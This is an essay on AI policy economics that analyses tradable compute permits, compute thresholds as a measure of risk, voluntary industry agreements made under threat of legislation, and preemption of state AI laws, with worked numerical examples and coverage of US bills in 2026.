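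Suppose the government gives developers A and B permits for 50 units of computing power each. The last unit A uses is worth $70 million to it, and the last unit B uses is worth $30 million. With each permit A buys from B, the value of the last unit falls by $1 million for A and rises by $1 million for B. They trade until A has 70 units and B has 30, when the last unit is worth $50 million to each. The trades leave them $400 million better off in total, and the government doesn't need to know what computing power is worth to either of them.

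In 1972, David Montgomery showed that trading permits in a competitive market can meet a pollution limit at the lowest cost, however the government first distributes them. With only a few frontier developers, the distribution matters more. Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that a company with market power can distort trading unless it starts with the number of permits it will end up using. An established developer might also buy permits just to keep them from a newcomer. If competition would cost the established developer $2 billion and the permits were worth $500 million to the newcomer, it could outbid the newcomer and leave the permits unused.

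Trading could make AI more dangerous if the danger depends on the largest model rather than the total. In the example, the largest possible training run grows from 50 units to 70 after the trade, although the total stays at 100. Trading can similarly concentrate the harm from some kinds of pollution in one place. A separate limit on each training run would solve this problem but prevent some profitable trades.

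Computing power is also an unreliable measure of danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would have needed eight times the limit two years earlier. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and developers would lobby against each reduction.

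The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness, even though it doesn't limit how much computing power developers can use. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it, so some dangerous models could fall outside the rules if training becomes more efficient.

Permits have the advantage that large amounts of computing power are easier to check than a developer's beliefs or costs. They suit a government that wants to slow the whole industry, but they are less useful for telling a safe model from a dangerous one of the same size.

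### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Developers may agree to restrictions voluntarily if they expect a law to impose worse ones. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A company and a regulator negotiate over how much the company will reduce pollution, and if they don't agree, a legislature may impose a reduction.

The same reasoning applies to a delay. Suppose a law would make A wait four months. Each month is worth $200 million to others, and later months are worth nothing. Waiting costs A $100 million a month under a voluntary agreement, but $150 million under the law, which allows it less flexibility. The law would therefore cost A $600 million in total. If the chance that it passes is p, A will agree to wait for up to

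6p months.

The law would produce a net benefit of $200 million, while each month of voluntary delay produces a net benefit of $100 million. The regulator will therefore accept any delay of at least

2p months.

If p is 40%, they can agree on any delay from 0.8 to 2.4 months. Without an agreement, the expected delay is 1.6 months. So the agreement may protect the public more or less than the threatened law would, depending on who bargains better. If p is at least two thirds, a regulator with all the bargaining power can get A to agree to the full four months. If p is zero, A has no reason to agree to anything.

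Here again, the starting allocation of rights affects the bargain. The chance that the law will pass makes A's right to release less valuable, which changes the result even if the law never passes. But the example assumes that both sides know the figures. If the regulator overestimates A's fear of the law, it may ask for too much and end up with no agreement.

Threatening the whole industry with a law also gives each developer a reason to let the others make the concessions. Na Li Dawson and Segerson found in 2008 that an agreement can survive this problem, with some companies staying out while the rest do enough to prevent the law. In AI, the companies that stay out might be the ones with the most dangerous models.

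The White House accord looks like an agreement reached under a weak threat. AP reports that President Donald Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that could hold the industry back. On the day executives signed the accord, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The companies conceded little, as expected when p is low. But the White House may not have wanted more from them, and a stronger threat from Congress would then have made less difference.

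The threat grew in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president can still veto a bill. If every member voted and every Democrat backed an override, it would also need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

State laws are a further threat that Congress can offer to remove. The Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws for three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks.

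Suppose state rules cost A $60 million a year. If a federal law that cost $50 million a year replaced them, A would save $10 million and would support the law. If the state rules stayed in force and compliance with one set didn't help with the other, the federal law would raise A's costs to $110 million, and A would oppose it. Replacing state laws can therefore win the industry's support for federal oversight. But the public gives up the chance that a state will later adopt stricter rules, which might be a serious loss if Congress then fails to update its own law.

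Democrats now seem less willing to override stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues say that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also let states adopt stronger protections, and it includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

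Some developers have proposed laws themselves. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline that went further than his company's earlier draft bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline would let the government block models after independent testing, and might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build their successors. The stronger threat from Congress may have influenced his proposal, but it can't fully explain it, because he had called for a slower pace in September, before the election.
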